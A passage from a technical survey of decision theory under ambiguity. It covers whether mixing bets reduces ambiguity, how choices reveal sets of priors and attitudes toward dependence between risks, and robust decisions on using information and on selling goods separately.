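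Heo calls the corresponding property of preferences *Multi-issue Uncertainty Aversion* and studies it for *invariant biseparable preferences*. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci introduced this class in 2004. It keeps all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except uncertainty aversion. In this class, a person's belief about each event is a number that reflects their willingness to bet on it, and these numbers need not add up as probabilities do.

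Heo proves that the property holds exactly when beliefs meet two conditions. The marginal beliefs must be *superadditive*, meaning that when two events cannot both happen, the number assigned to "one or the other" is at least the sum of the numbers assigned to each. The *core* of the joint belief, which is the set of probability distributions that give every event at least the number the joint belief assigns it, must also be rich. Heo uses this richness condition to compare how averse a person is to uncertainty about different sets of issues.

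The Choquet rule gives a simple example of the preference Heo has in mind. Suppose a person knows that each of two urns yields red with probability one half but has no idea how the draws are related. Bet R1 pays $100 if the ball from the first urn is red, and bet R2 pays $100 if the ball from the second urn is red. After the draws, a coin toss decides which bet counts. Once the balls are drawn but before the toss, the chance of winning is 1 if both balls are red, ½ if only one is, and 0 if neither is.

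The lowest probability of at least one red ball is 0.5, and the lowest probability of two red balls is 0. The Choquet rule therefore values the coin toss at ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25, compared with 0.5 for R1 or R2 alone. According to *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015), a person who follows this rule satisfies uncertainty aversion exactly when the lower probability is convex, and the lower probability over the full marginal class is not convex.

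The coin toss also requires finer distinctions than either bet. R1 divides the four states into two groups with known probabilities, while the coin toss divides them into three groups with unknown probabilities. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) notes that Schmeidler observed that mixing can have this effect. It describes a cautious person who gives an act they do not fully understand the lowest value consistent with monotonicity and with their ranking of the acts they do understand.

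If this person understands only single-urn acts, the coin toss is again worth 0.25, because the best single-urn act that never yields more than the coin toss is a 50% chance of the prize if red is drawn from urn 1 (or urn 2). If the person also understands mixtures of single-urn acts, the coin toss is worth 0.5, because it is such a mixture. The dispute is therefore largely about whether someone who understands two bets also understands a coin toss between them.

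### Tossing a coin or splitting the stake

Let r be the probability that both balls are red. Since each urn yields red half the time, both balls are also black with probability r, and exactly one is red with probability 1 − 2r. The coin toss wins with probability

r + ½(1 − 2r) = ½.

The unknown r cancels out because a stronger positive link makes two red balls more likely, but also makes two black balls more likely by the same amount.

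The person could instead split the stake and receive $50 for each red ball. If their utility is the square root of money, the expected utility is

10r + 7.07(1 − 2r) = 7.07 − 4.14r.

This does depend on r. It is 7.07 if the colours always differ, 6.04 if the draws are independent and 5 if the colours always match. A single bet is also worth 5. The next table compares the three options under different decision rules:

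| Decision rule | Single bet | Coin toss | Split stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected utility, independent draws** | 5 | 5 | 6.04 |
| **Maxmin, r from 0.2 to 0.3** | 5 | 5 | 5.83 |
| **Maxmin, r from 0 to 0.5** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Choquet, r from 0 to 0.5** | 5 | 2.5 | 3.54 |

Neither kind of mixing reduces ambiguity here, because R1 has none. Splitting the stake adds some, but it also reduces risk, so it is still at least as good as a single bet for a risk-averse person with any belief about r. When exactly one ball is red, the split pays a certain $50, which gives utility 7.07, while the coin toss gives a 50% chance of $100, which has expected utility 5. In every other case, the two pay the same.

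Heo's worry about dependence thus applies more directly to the split, but it is not a good reason for a risk-averse person who knows the marginals to refuse the split. Even in the worst case, the split is no worse for them than a single bet. Since the split is at least as good as the coin toss in every state, someone who satisfies monotonicity and still refuses the split must also prefer R1 to the coin toss.

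Tossing a coin to choose between two acts can reduce ambiguity when each act does well where the other does badly. Same and Different are both ambiguous if r is unknown, but a coin toss between them gives a one-half chance of winning whatever the colours are.

Bets on different urns can also hedge each other if the marginals are ambiguous. Suppose the chances of red are p₁ and p₂, each between 0.4 and 0.6. A fair coin toss between the two bets on red wins with probability ½p₁ + ½p₂. If both chances could be 0.4 at once, its maxmin value is 0.4, the same as for R1. But if the person knows that the urns have opposite compositions, so that p₂ = 1 − p₁, the value is 0.5. The gain depends on whether both chances can be low at once. For given p₁ and p₂, dependence between the draws does not affect the probability of winning.

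### What the axioms require

If R1 and R2 are equally good, the axioms have different implications for a coin toss between them:

| Axiom | Proposed by | Coin toss compared with R1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertainty aversion** | Gilboa and Schmeidler | At least as good |
| **Strong Exchangeability** | Epstein and Seo | Exactly as good |
| **Neutral independence** | Bauch and Hartmann | Exactly as good |
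| **Negative Uncorrelated Independence** | Ellis | Exactly as good |
| **Multi-issue Uncertainty Aversion** | Heo | Can be worse |

Epstein and Seo's axiom applies because R2 is R1 with the urns swapped, so it excludes the hedge between urns of opposite composition. Their later belief-function model also makes the coin toss between R1 and R2 worth exactly as much as R1. With the earlier weights of 0.4 for each colour, the event that at least one ball is red has weight 0.64, and the event that both are red has weight 0.16. The coin toss is worth half the sum of these weights, 0.40, which is also the value of R1.

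Bauch and Hartmann derive equality by applying the classical independence condition to dependence-neutral acts. Their axioms allow the split stake any value from 5 to 7.07, so it cannot be worse than a single bet either.

Ellis's axiom, like Heo's, gives simple options an advantage over complicated ones. But Ellis treats a lottery over single assets as simple, while Heo allows a mixture of two simple acts to be worse than either. Ellis calls the two approaches complementary.

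A weaker form of uncertainty aversion allows Heo's preference. *Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility and* (2025) studies an axiom that requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either act only when the mixture is a perfect hedge. A coin toss between R1 and B1 is a perfect hedge because it gives a 50% chance in every state. The axiom does not restrict the value of a coin toss between R1 and R2, since that mixture is not a perfect hedge. The Choquet person in the table above satisfies this axiom, which is enough to accommodate Ellsberg's pattern.

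### Whether the coin lands first

In an Anscombe–Aumann act, the state resolves before the lottery, so the person can consider each pair of colours and ask what chance of winning the coin would give them. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) accept this reasoning when the ambiguous source resolves first, but challenge it when the order is reversed. For example, a bet that wins on "heads and red" or "tails and black" has a 50% chance of winning for each colour. But if the coin lands first, the person is left with a bet on red or a bet on black, and both are ambiguous.

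There are two ways to apply the maxmin rule to a coin toss between acts f and g. One can average the worst cases,

½ min EU(f) + ½ min EU(g),

or take the worst case of the average,

min [½ EU(f) + ½ EU(g)].

Suppose the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.7, and a coin toss decides whether a person bets on red or black. Averaging the worst cases of the two bets gives 0.3, so hedging has no benefit, while taking the worst case of their average gives 0.5. Averaging the worst cases fits a person who thinks about each bet as they will see it after the coin has landed. Monet and Vergopoulos later axiomatised a Choquet rule with the evaluation order reversed, which Bauch and Hartmann cite as *Expected Choquet Utility*.

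The order in which the lottery and the state resolve does not determine which calculation a person uses. In Ellis's model, the lottery resolves first, but the investor still takes the worst case of the average and can strictly prefer to randomise. In a 2020 presentation, Ellis listed this preference among the model's "features (or bugs)".

Hedging with a coin toss can look like a mistake if the person can reconsider after the toss. Someone who values a coin toss between a bet on red and a bet on black at 0.5 would turn down a known 40% chance of the same prize. Once the coin has landed, they hold a single bet that they value at 0.3, and they would swap it for the 40% chance. The hedge works only if they commit before the toss to keeping whichever bet the coin selects.

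With R1 and R2 and known marginals, this problem does not arise. Both maxmin calculations give 0.5, and each bet is still worth 0.5 after the toss. The order matters more for Heo's argument, because if the coin lands first, the person has to consider only one urn. Someone with Choquet preferences who averages the values of the two bets then values the coin toss at 0.5 instead of 0.25. Splitting the stake exposes them to both urns regardless.

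*A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion* (Epstein, 1999) proposes a definition suited to Savage's setting, where acts yield prizes rather than lotteries. If the prizes are amounts of money, averaging two acts means splitting the stake between them. As the square-root example shows, people may like splitting the stake only because they are risk-averse, so this preference does not by itself reveal their attitude to ambiguity.

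### Observations that would decide

The two urns with numbered balls from the previous section would suit a test, because players know each marginal but not how the colours match up. An experimenter could toss the coin after the draw and find the known chance of the prize that a player considers as good as the coin toss between R1 and R2. Bauch and Hartmann's axioms and the maxmin rule both imply 50%. A lower figure would support Heo and count against uncertainty aversion, provided the player values R1 and R2 at 50% each. A higher figure would violate neutral independence but not uncertainty aversion. It would also violate the maxmin rule if the player accepts the stated marginals.

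A low figure could also reflect a general dislike of complicated bets. De Clippel and colleagues found that people are cautious about complex options. This caution extends to compound risks and is stronger among people who are more ambiguity-averse in Ellsberg's sense. Showing that players who dislike the coin toss are also averse to ambiguity would therefore not rule out this explanation. A better control is to repeat the test with two half-red urns and tell players that the draws are independent. If they undervalue that coin toss just as much, unknown dependence does not explain the low figure.

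Tossing the coin before the draw would test whether the order matters. A player who values the mixed bet at 40% when the coin is tossed after the draw, but at 50% when it is tossed before, probably objects to thinking about both urns at once. A coin toss between Same and Different would then distinguish the two forms of uncertainty aversion. If the same player values Same and Different at 40% each but the coin toss between them at 50%, they accept perfect hedges and reject only the broader claim that mixing never hurts.

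The payment method could invalidate all of these comparisons. Experimenters often ask several questions and pay for one at random, which amounts to a lottery over the player's answers. Suppose one question offers a choice between R1 and Same, and another offers a choice between B1 and Different. Choosing R1 and B1 gives a 50% chance of winning in every state, and so does choosing Same and Different. A player who treats the session as a single act would therefore be indifferent between these two plans, however much they dislike dependence ambiguity. Wakker (2026) traces disputes about random payment and about hedging in ambiguity measurement to a common "monotonicity problem". Asking each player only one question avoids the hedge but requires many more players.

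Players may also not realise that r cancels out. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2024) reports that subjects' behaviour in an experiment reflected an incomplete understanding of the problem, and that further clarification moved their choices towards the predictions of ambiguity-aversion models. An experimenter should therefore run the test before and after showing players the calculation. If most of those who undervalued the coin toss change their minds, Heo's preference describes difficulty working out a mixture's value. If they still prefer R1, the objection to uncertainty aversion is much stronger.

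## When choices reveal the set of priors

An experimenter who knows how a maxmin player values every act can work out the player's prior set exactly, because by Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem only one closed convex set fits the player's choices. If V(f) is the player's value for act f, the set contains the distributions under which every act f has an expected utility of at least V(f). If two different closed convex sets fitted the same choices, one would contain a distribution p outside the other, and a flat surface would separate p from that other set. The surface corresponds to an act whose expected utility is lower under p than under every member of the other set, so the two sets would give this act different values.

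In practice, observers see choices among far fewer acts and cannot assume that the person follows the maxmin rule. Both problems limit what they can infer about dependence.

### Inferring dependence from bets

With two binary risks and known marginals, two bets are enough to reveal the set of priors. Suppose an owner's prior set for fire and flood contains every a from 0 to 0.04. A bet that both disasters strike wins with probability 0.01 + a, so the owner finds it as good as a known 1% chance of the same prize. A bet that they do not both strike wins with probability 0.99 − a, so the owner finds it as good as a known 95% chance. An observer can solve 0.01 + a = 0.01 for the lowest a and 0.99 − a = 0.95 for the highest. In general, the value of a bet on an event is the event's lowest probability, and 1 minus the value of a bet against the event is its highest probability.

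If the marginals are ambiguous too, bets on events may not be enough to identify the set of priors. Suppose at most one of two firms can fail, which leaves three states: A fails, B fails or neither fails. One prior set contains all weighted averages of the six distributions that give these states the probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 in some order. Another contains the weighted averages of only three of them: (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/2, 1/6). In both sets, the probability of each state ranges from 1/6 to 1/2, so any given bet has the same value under either set. But an act that yields utility 0 if A fails, 1 if B fails and 2 if neither fails is worth 2/3 with the first set and 5/6 with the second. To distinguish the sets, an observer has to offer acts with more than two levels of utility.

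For someone who maximises expected utility, the calculation that revealed a bank's belief about joint default in an earlier example extends to any number of risks. In the general formula of Bauch and Hartmann, V(s) is the value of a bet that yields one unit of utility in the state s = (s₁, …, sₙ) and nothing otherwise, and V(sᵢ) is the value of the same bet on the outcome sᵢ of risk i alone:

q(s) = V(s) − V(s₁) × … × V(sₙ).

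The formula can mislead if the person has a set of priors. For the owner above, it gives 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0, which looks like a belief in independence. If the observer infers the probability of "both" from the opposite bet, the formula gives 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Before using the formula, an observer should check that the values of each bet and its opposite add up to 1. This owner's values for the bets on and against "both" add up to only 0.96.

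Option prices can also contain information about dependence. In another example of Bauch and Hartmann, two shares cost $100 each and the interest rate is 25%. The first share will be worth $200 or $50, and the second $175 or $25. If there are no opportunities for riskless profit, the share prices imply that the first share rises with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 2/3, though these probabilities need not be anyone's beliefs. The share prices leave only one number undetermined, a, where 1/3 + a is the probability that both shares rise.

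An option on the better of the two shares depends on a. Suppose it pays the amount by which the higher share price exceeds $100. (The paper gives this threshold as $150, but its results are those for $100.) The option pays $100 if the first share rises, $75 if only the second rises and nothing if neither does. Its price is therefore

[100 × 1/2 + 75 × (1/3 − a)] / 1.25 = 60 − 60a.

Since a can be anything from −1/6 to 1/6, the share prices alone allow any option price from $50 to $70. An option price of $57 in the market would imply a = 0.05.

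The same option can reveal a set of priors. Suppose a risk-neutral investor with these marginals follows the maxmin rule and would pay at most $54 for the option but sell it for no less than $63. The buying price reflects the highest value of a that the investor considers, 0.10, and the selling price reflects the lowest, −0.05.

### When the acts are too few

People who buy shares choose how much of each to hold, and seldom bet on particular combinations of returns. Suppose an investor can choose only the amounts x and y of two assets with returns X and Y, and has quadratic utility, u(w) = w − kw². The expected utility of the portfolio is

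xE[X] + yE[Y] − k(x²E[X²] + y²E[Y²] + 2xyE[XY]).

The marginals determine every term except the last, and the dependence between the risks affects that term only through their covariance. We therefore cannot use the investor's choices to distinguish two joint distributions that have the same marginals and the same covariance.

Such distributions can be very different. Let each return be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and consider this joint distribution:

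| | Y = −1 | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X = −1** | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| **X = 0** | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **X = 1** | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |

The covariance is zero, as it would be under independence, because the four corners cancel. But the returns are dependent, since one asset stays unchanged exactly when the other does. The largest possible loss on one unit of each asset, 2, has probability 1/6, compared with 1/9 under independence.

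If the investor follows the maxmin rule, the worst case is the highest covariance in the prior set when holding both assets, and the lowest when holding one and shorting the other. The investor's choices reveal this range of covariances but nothing else about dependence, even though specifying a joint distribution with these marginals takes four numbers.

One remedy is to offer another act, such as a bet that neither asset changes, which wins with probability 1/3 under the table's distribution and 1/9 under independence. A different utility function could also reveal the difference. An investor with exponential utility, u(w) = −e^(−w), would value one unit of each asset less under the table's distribution than under independence, because this function gives large losses more weight than a quadratic one does.

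### Assets that an investor understands

The problem is more basic in the general form of Ellis's model, where every asset has its own copy of the states and neither the enlarged state space nor the prior set is unique. Suppose an observer wants to know whether an investor thinks share A could double in a state where share B halves. The observer could offer a bet on share A doubling, but the bet is a separate asset with its own copy of the states. The investor may not see how it is connected to share A, so their attitude to the bet may reveal nothing about the share.

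Ellis and Piccione's concept of *understanding* addresses this difficulty. Roughly, an investor understands a class of assets if the only combinations of those assets' outcomes that affect the investor's choices are ones that can really occur. The exact condition compares two lotteries over portfolios. If the first is at least as good as the second under every assignment of outcomes in which all assets in the class yield what they would in one common state, the investor must find it at least as good overall.

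For example, Ellis and Piccione pair the earlier Celsius bet with a second one that pays $100 if tomorrow's high is at least 30 °C. Someone who understands bets in Celsius treats the two together as a certain $100, even if they cannot convert to Fahrenheit.

Ellis calls a class of assets *rich* if, for every assignment of monetary payoffs to states, it contains an asset with those payoffs. Under his *Non-Singularity* assumption, every asset belongs to a rich class that the investor understands. The observer can then study an asset using others that the investor correctly connects to it.

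Under Non-Singularity, Ellis's axioms hold if and only if the investor follows the version of the model with one copy of the states for each class. The classes are the coarsest that fit the investor's choices. Both the classes and the investor's probability distribution over the true states are unique. The utility function is unique up to its scale and zero point, and the set of priors is unique if the utility function is not a polynomial.

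Non-Singularity is a strong assumption because it concerns both what the investor understands and which assets exist. It is easiest to defend when it is clear what determines the classes. Ellis and Piccione, who use a slightly weaker definition of richness, give as one example a market in which investors understand how every derivative relates to its underlying asset. Each asset then forms a class with its own derivatives, and the observer can use options on a share to study the investor's beliefs about that share.

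Assuming instead that the investor ranks all acts on the enlarged state space would bring back the bets on impossible temperatures. Ellis and Piccione also object that the theorist would have to choose the classes in advance.

Suppose an investor thinks each temperature bet has an even chance of winning, and that the probability r that both win could be anything from 0 to 0.1. If their utility is the square root of money, the expected utility of holding both bets is 10 − 5.86r. The worst case is r = 0.1, which makes the bets as good as a certain $89. The long–short pair plus $100 has expected utility 7.07 + 5.86r, so its worst case is r = 0 and it is as good as a certain $50. An observer can work backwards from these two amounts to the range of r. If the investor were risk-neutral, they would value each portfolio at $100 whatever the range, and the observer could not infer anything about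 r.

### What a polynomial cannot detect

Risk neutrality is the simplest case of polynomial utility. A less obvious example is a cubic utility function applied to four fair coins, each in a different understanding class. The coins are independent under one joint distribution. Under the other, only the eight sequences with an even number of heads can occur, and they are equally likely.

Any three of the coins are independent under both distributions. Under the second, the first three coins can land in eight ways, each with probability 1/8, and together they determine the fourth. The dependence appears only when one looks at all four coins.

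Suppose a portfolio pays amounts x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, each depending on one coin. A cubic utility function of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ expands into terms such as x₁x₂x₃ and x₁²x₄, none of which involves more than three coins. Every term therefore has the same expected value under both distributions, and so the portfolio has the same expected utility. Lotteries over portfolios don't distinguish the distributions either, because they only average these expected utilities. But with exponential utility, −e^(−(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)) is minus a product of four factors, one for each coin, so its expected value depends on all four coins together.

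A bet that the number of heads is even would distinguish the two distributions, since it always wins under one and wins half the time under the other. But this bet is not a sum of bets on single coins. If someone sold it as a single asset, its value would reflect the investor's belief about the true states, not their doubt about how the four classes are related.

Among investors who are never risk-seeking, the exception for polynomials applies only to those who are risk-neutral. In Ellis's model, utility increases over all amounts of money, positive and negative, and a polynomial that does this must curve upwards somewhere unless it is a straight line. An investor whose utility curves upwards would sometimes seek risk. Ellis and Piccione note that beliefs about dependence are unique for many standard utility functions, including those with constant absolute or constant relative risk aversion.

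Even if the set of priors is unique in theory, an observer may not be able to find it in practice. Consider an investor with $10,000 and logarithmic utility who wins or loses $100 on each coin. If two coins always match instead of being independent, holding both is worth about $1 less. If four coins always show an even number of heads, holding all four is worth only about $0.0006 less than if they were independent. Most utility functions are almost quadratic over small stakes, so choices reveal little about dependence beyond covariances.

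### Caution or belief

All of this assumes that the person considers only the worst case. Under the *α-maxmin* rule, a more relaxed owner gives weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best case, with the same α for every act.

Let α be 0.75 and let the owner consider every a from −0.01 to 0.09. For acts that gain when fire and flood coincide, the owner behaves as if a were

0.75 × (−0.01) + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.015.

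For acts that lose when the risks coincide, the weights are reversed and the result is 0.065. These two values are the worst cases for a person who follows the maxmin rule and considers only values of a from 0.015 to 0.065, so the two people make the same choices among all acts. They do so even though the first considers every possible dependence and is moderately cautious, while the second considers half that range and is as cautious as the maxmin rule allows.

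Many other combinations of α and the owner's range produce these choices too. The range affects behaviour only through its midpoint, here 0.04, and its width multiplied by 2α − 1. For example, α = 0.9 with a from about 0.009 to 0.071 produces the same choices. Given the known marginals, the range of a cannot be wider than 0.10, so the observer can conclude that α is at least 0.75 but cannot determine its exact value.

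When α is 0.5, the second feature is always zero. An owner who considers every a from −0.01 to 0.09 and gives equal weight to the best and worst cases behaves exactly like someone who is certain that a = 0.04, so the owner's choices show no sign of ambiguity.

The problem extends beyond dependence. Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, illustrates it with another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. A person who follows the maxmin rule and thinks the probability of green is between 1/6 and 1/2 makes the same choices as one who gives weight 3/4 to the worst case and allows any probability from 0 to 2/3. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uniqueness result is still correct, but it applies only if the observer assumes that the person uses the maxmin rule.

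### Preferences that no hedge can reverse

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, try to find the set without assuming any particular attitude to ambiguity. They work with invariant biseparable preferences, the class that Heo uses, which need not satisfy uncertainty aversion. In their terms, a person *unambiguously* prefers f to g if

λf + (1 − λ)h ≽ λg + (1 − λ)h

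for every act h and every λ greater than 0 and at most 1. In other words, no opportunity to hedge would reverse the preference. Klaus Nehring had proposed an equivalent idea in a talk in 1996.

Suppose the owner with a from 0.015 to 0.065 and α = 1 compares a bet that both disasters strike with a known 5% chance of the same prize. The bet is worth 0.025, so the owner prefers the known chance. Now mix each option half and half with a bet that the disasters do not both strike. The first mixture gives a 50% chance of winning in every state and is worth 0.5. The second is worth

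½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.925 = 0.4875.

The preference has reversed, so it was not unambiguous. If the known chance were 2% instead of 5%, the owner would prefer the bet, and no mixture would reverse that preference.

Ghirardato and colleagues prove that there is a unique closed convex set C of distributions such that the person unambiguously prefers f to g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in C. For someone who follows the maxmin rule, C is the prior set. The two owners in the previous example make the same choices, and C depends only on choices, so for both of them C contains the values of a from 0.015 to 0.065.

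With finitely many states, the observer can also calculate C by slightly raising the utility that an act yields in one state and measuring how much the act's value rises. For an expected-utility maximiser, the ratio of the rise in value to the rise in utility is always the probability of that state. For the owner, it depends on the act. Raising the utility in "flood only" gives a ratio of 0.075 if the act is a bet on both disasters and 0.025 if it is a bet on "fire only". Doing this for every state produces a whole distribution, with a = 0.015 for the first act and a = 0.065 for the second. C consists of all weighted averages of the distributions that different acts produce in this way.

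Ghirardato and colleagues then write the value of every act as a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility over C, with a weight that can depend on the act. Given C, the weight is unique for every act whose expected utility varies over C. Two acts must have the same weight if their expected utilities put the distributions in C in the same order. For both owners, the weight on the lowest expected utility is 1.

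Bauch and Hartmann also obtain a unique weight, but they use the full marginal class instead of C. For the same choices, their weight is 0.75. Each weight is therefore unique only relative to its set. Fixing the set in advance is simple when the marginals are known, but it can be misleading. As an earlier example showed, someone who is certain that fire and flood are independent gets a weight of 0.9 for one bet and 0.1 for another. In Ghirardato and colleagues' approach, this person's C contains only the independent product, so there is no weight to interpret.

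α-maxmin requires the weight to be the same for all acts, and Ghirardato and colleagues give a condition under which it is. Every act has a range of known lotteries that the person ranks neither unambiguously above nor unambiguously below it. If two acts have the same range, the person must be indifferent between them. This condition yields a constant α, and both α and C are unique if C has more than one member.

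With finitely many states, however, this condition admits only the two extreme attitudes, α = 0 and α = 1, unless C has a single member. An α-maxmin person evaluates each act under an average of a worst-case and a best-case distribution from C. If α is strictly between 0 and 1 and the two distributions differ, their average can't be an extreme point of C. The person's choices therefore reveal a set smaller than C, as in the owner's case. Intermediate values of α can still describe how someone thinks, but this method will not recover them.

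Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Someone who notices ambiguity but ignores it will have a set C with a single member. The method also attributes every violation of the classical independence axiom to ambiguity, so C will be too large for people who violate the axiom even when all the odds are known. In a study of dependence, an observer could check for this by offering the same person bets with known joint probabilities, but Ghirardato and colleagues do not want their definition to rely on events that the observer assumes to be unambiguous.

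### Plausible priors

Siniscalchi's more basic objection is that the set C is unique only if we require unambiguous preference to be represented by agreement among all its members. Other sets can represent the same preferences in other ways, so uniqueness alone does not show that the person regards each member of C as a possible description of the world.

His alternative identifies one distribution at a time. A distribution P is a *plausible prior* if there is a convex set of acts, including all constant acts, on which the person behaves like an expected-utility maximiser and P is the only distribution that fits those choices. The owner whose a ranges from 0.015 to 0.065 has exactly two plausible priors. The owner behaves as if a = 0.015 when choosing among acts that gain when fire and flood coincide, and as if a = 0.065 when choosing among acts that lose when they coincide. The distributions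 with values of a in between are in C, but they are not plausible priors because no such set of acts identifies any of them uniquely.

The three approaches describe the same choices in different ways:

| Approach | Values of a | Weight on the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| **Bauch and Hartmann** | All from −0.01 to 0.09 | 0.75 |
| **Ghirardato and colleagues** | All from 0.015 to 0.065 | 1 |
| **Siniscalchi** | Only 0.015 and 0.065 | Not part of the definition |

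Siniscalchi replaces uncertainty aversion with an axiom under which acts that yield nearly the same thing in every state cannot hedge each other. Together with Gilboa and Schmeidler's other axioms, this axiom implies that there are finitely many plausible priors and that an act's expected utilities under them determine its value. A person who follows the maxmin rule satisfies the axiom exactly when their set of priors, C, has finitely many extreme points. Those points are then the plausible priors, and C is the set of all their weighted averages.

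Treating only the extreme points of the prior set as plausible has an advantage when both marginals are ambiguous. Suppose a player is sure that the draws from two urns are independent and thinks the chance of red in each could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The convex prior set contains many dependent distributions, but its four extreme points are all independent products, so the draws are independent under every plausible prior.

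The approach works less well when the prior set is curved. In Siniscalchi's three-state example, the prior set is a disc around the uniform distribution. Every act has a worst-case distribution on the edge of the disc, but two acts share that distribution only if their utilities differ only by a change of scale and an added constant. Choices among so few acts never identify a distribution uniquely, so the decision maker has no plausible priors, although the prior set is unique.

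A similar problem arises for a player who is sure that two urns have the same composition, with a chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6. The only plausible priors are those at the ends of this range, where the chance is 0.4 or 0.6 in both urns. Both give the bet that the colours match a probability of 0.52, but the player values it at 0.50 because they also consider a chance of 0.5 in both urns. An observer therefore needs the whole set of priors, not just the plausible ones, to explain the player's choices.

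Neither method can distinguish the two owners, because their choices are identical. The observer has to judge which one they are facing from the information the owner has. If the owner has good records for fire and for flood separately but none that link them, the observer can reasonably assume that the owner considers the full range of a, and so interpret the choices as α = 0.75.

### Choices made after new information

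The observer also has to consider when the person chooses. Lim's 2026 paper *Partially Identified Ambiguity* considers data that can never fully settle the question of interest, and examines when the sets of beliefs people hold after seeing such data are consistent with the set they started with.

In Lim's example, an official must decide whether to approve a policy. Its effect in a study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of that number. Data from the study can show whether the effect there is −2 or 2, but not where the target effect lies within the resulting interval, from −3 to −1 or from 1 to 3. Suppose the official considers every prior that gives each interval probability one half and has an average target effect of zero. The official then values the policy at 0 before seeing the data, since the average is the same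 under every prior.

Now suppose the data reveal the study effect perfectly. After bad news, the worst case is an effect of −3, and after good news it is an effect of 1. These average −1, so on average the official values the policy less after seeing the data than before. The official's priors linked the two intervals, because a very bad effect in one required a very good effect in the other, but taking the worst case in each interval separately ignores this link.

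Lim assumes that all the priors agree on how likely each possible result is. Suppose one picks a posterior distribution for each result, averages them using these probabilities, and repeats this for every possible selection. Lim proves that this reproduces the original prior set if and only if the set has *partially identified ambiguity*, meaning that one can build it by choosing a distribution within each interval separately and then averaging. The official's set fails this condition only because it restricts the average effect.

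Known marginals impose the same kind of restriction. Suppose an owner knows that fire and flood each have probability 0.1 but knows nothing about the dependence between them, and then learns whether there was a flood. Before the news, a bet on fire is worth 0.10. If there was a flood, the probability of fire could be anything from 0 to 1. If there was no flood, it could be anything from 0 to 1/9, so the bet is worth 0 in both cases.

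An observer who saw only the later choices and averaged the two ranges would get a probability of fire between 0 and

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2.

The observer would wrongly conclude that the owner was unsure how likely a fire was, when the owner knew this exactly and was unsure only about the dependence. To tell the two kinds of ambiguity apart, the observer has to record some choices before the owner hears about the flood.

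## How much dependence the set should allow

The axioms for known marginals keep a person's prior set inside the marginal class, but they don't determine how much of the class it should contain. Some theorists use the whole class. Others allow only limited departures from independence or, for asset returns, only correlations within a certain range. The choice affects what people do, since some sets lead them to ignore most of their information and others lead them to act almost as if their sources were independent.

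### Relying on one source

In an example from de Oliveira and colleagues, a health agency doesn't know how coughs and fevers are related. The most it can guarantee is 8.5, which it gets by treating everyone who coughs. Their theorem covers every problem with two states and two actions, and its proof shows how the worst case can make a second source of information worthless.

Let x be the share of Covid patients that the agency treats and y the share of flu patients. Half the patients have each disease, so the average payoff is

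½(30x − 20y) = 15x − 10y.

The agency can achieve x = 0.9 and y = 0.5 using coughs alone, or x = 0.5 and y = 0.1 using fevers alone. It can also treat everyone, treat no one or randomise between rules. An agency that sees both symptoms can do all of this under any joint distribution, but de Oliveira and colleagues show that under one joint distribution it can do nothing more. Under that distribution, the achievable pairs (x, y) form a polygon, and each corner comes from a rule that uses at most one symptom. The payoff is linear in x and y, so it is highest at a corner, which in this case is the rule based on coughs.

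An agency that assumed the symptoms were independent among patients with the same disease would instead treat a patient whenever either symptom, used alone, would lead it to do so. This rule is best under independence, where it gives 8.75, but it gives only 7.5 under the least favourable dependence. By relying on coughs, the agency gives up 0.25 if the symptoms are in fact independent and avoids a possible loss of 1.

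With more actions, using several sources can be best. Suppose a second treatment gains 30 for each flu patient and loses 20 for each Covid patient, and patients can receive both treatments. Basing both decisions on the same symptom guarantees 15. Basing the Covid treatment on coughs and the flu treatment on fevers guarantees 8.5 + 8.5 = 17. With two states, the agency never needs more sources than the number of actions minus one.

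Even the source that is most valuable on its own can add nothing to the others. In another example from the paper, headaches occur in 72% of Covid cases and 28% of flu cases. They are worth 8 for each treatment decision, or 16 in total, more than either of the other symptoms alone. But coughs are better for one decision and fevers for the other, so the agency can ignore headaches.

The theorem does not extend to three states, even with only two actions. Suppose acting yields 1 in the first and third states and −0.9 in the second, with these payoffs already weighted by the states' probabilities. One source reveals whether the state is the third, and another reveals whether it is the first. With either source alone, the person does best by always acting, which yields 1.1. The two sources together reveal the state, so the person can avoid the loss and get 2. The marginals determine the dependence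 here, because the state determines both signals.

De Oliveira and colleagues offer their theory as an explanation of why people ignore free information. In their theory, doubling every payoff does not change which sources a person should use, whereas theories in which information takes effort to process imply that people use more of it when the stakes rise.

### Selling goods separately

A seller who knows the distribution of buyers' values for each good, but not how those values are related, faces a similar problem. Carroll (2017), in *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, considers every joint distribution with the known marginals and proves that selling each good separately gives the seller the best guarantee.

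Suppose a shop has two goods that cost it nothing, and each buyer values each good at $1 or $2, with equal probability. Each good sold alone brings in an average of $1 per buyer at either price, so separate sales bring in $2. If the values are independent, the shop can do better by selling only a bundle of both goods for $3. Three-quarters of buyers accept, so the bundle brings in an average of $2.25. But if every buyer values both goods equally, only half accept, and the shop gets $1.50.

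In that case, no selling scheme can bring in more than $2. Let q be the average number of goods that a buyer with low values receives, allowing for lotteries. This buyer pays at most $q. A buyer with high values can gain at least $q by pretending to have low ones, so this buyer pays at most $(4 − q) for both goods. The average payment is therefore at most ½(q + 4 − q) = $2. Separate sales bring in $2 under every joint distribution, so they give the best guarantee.

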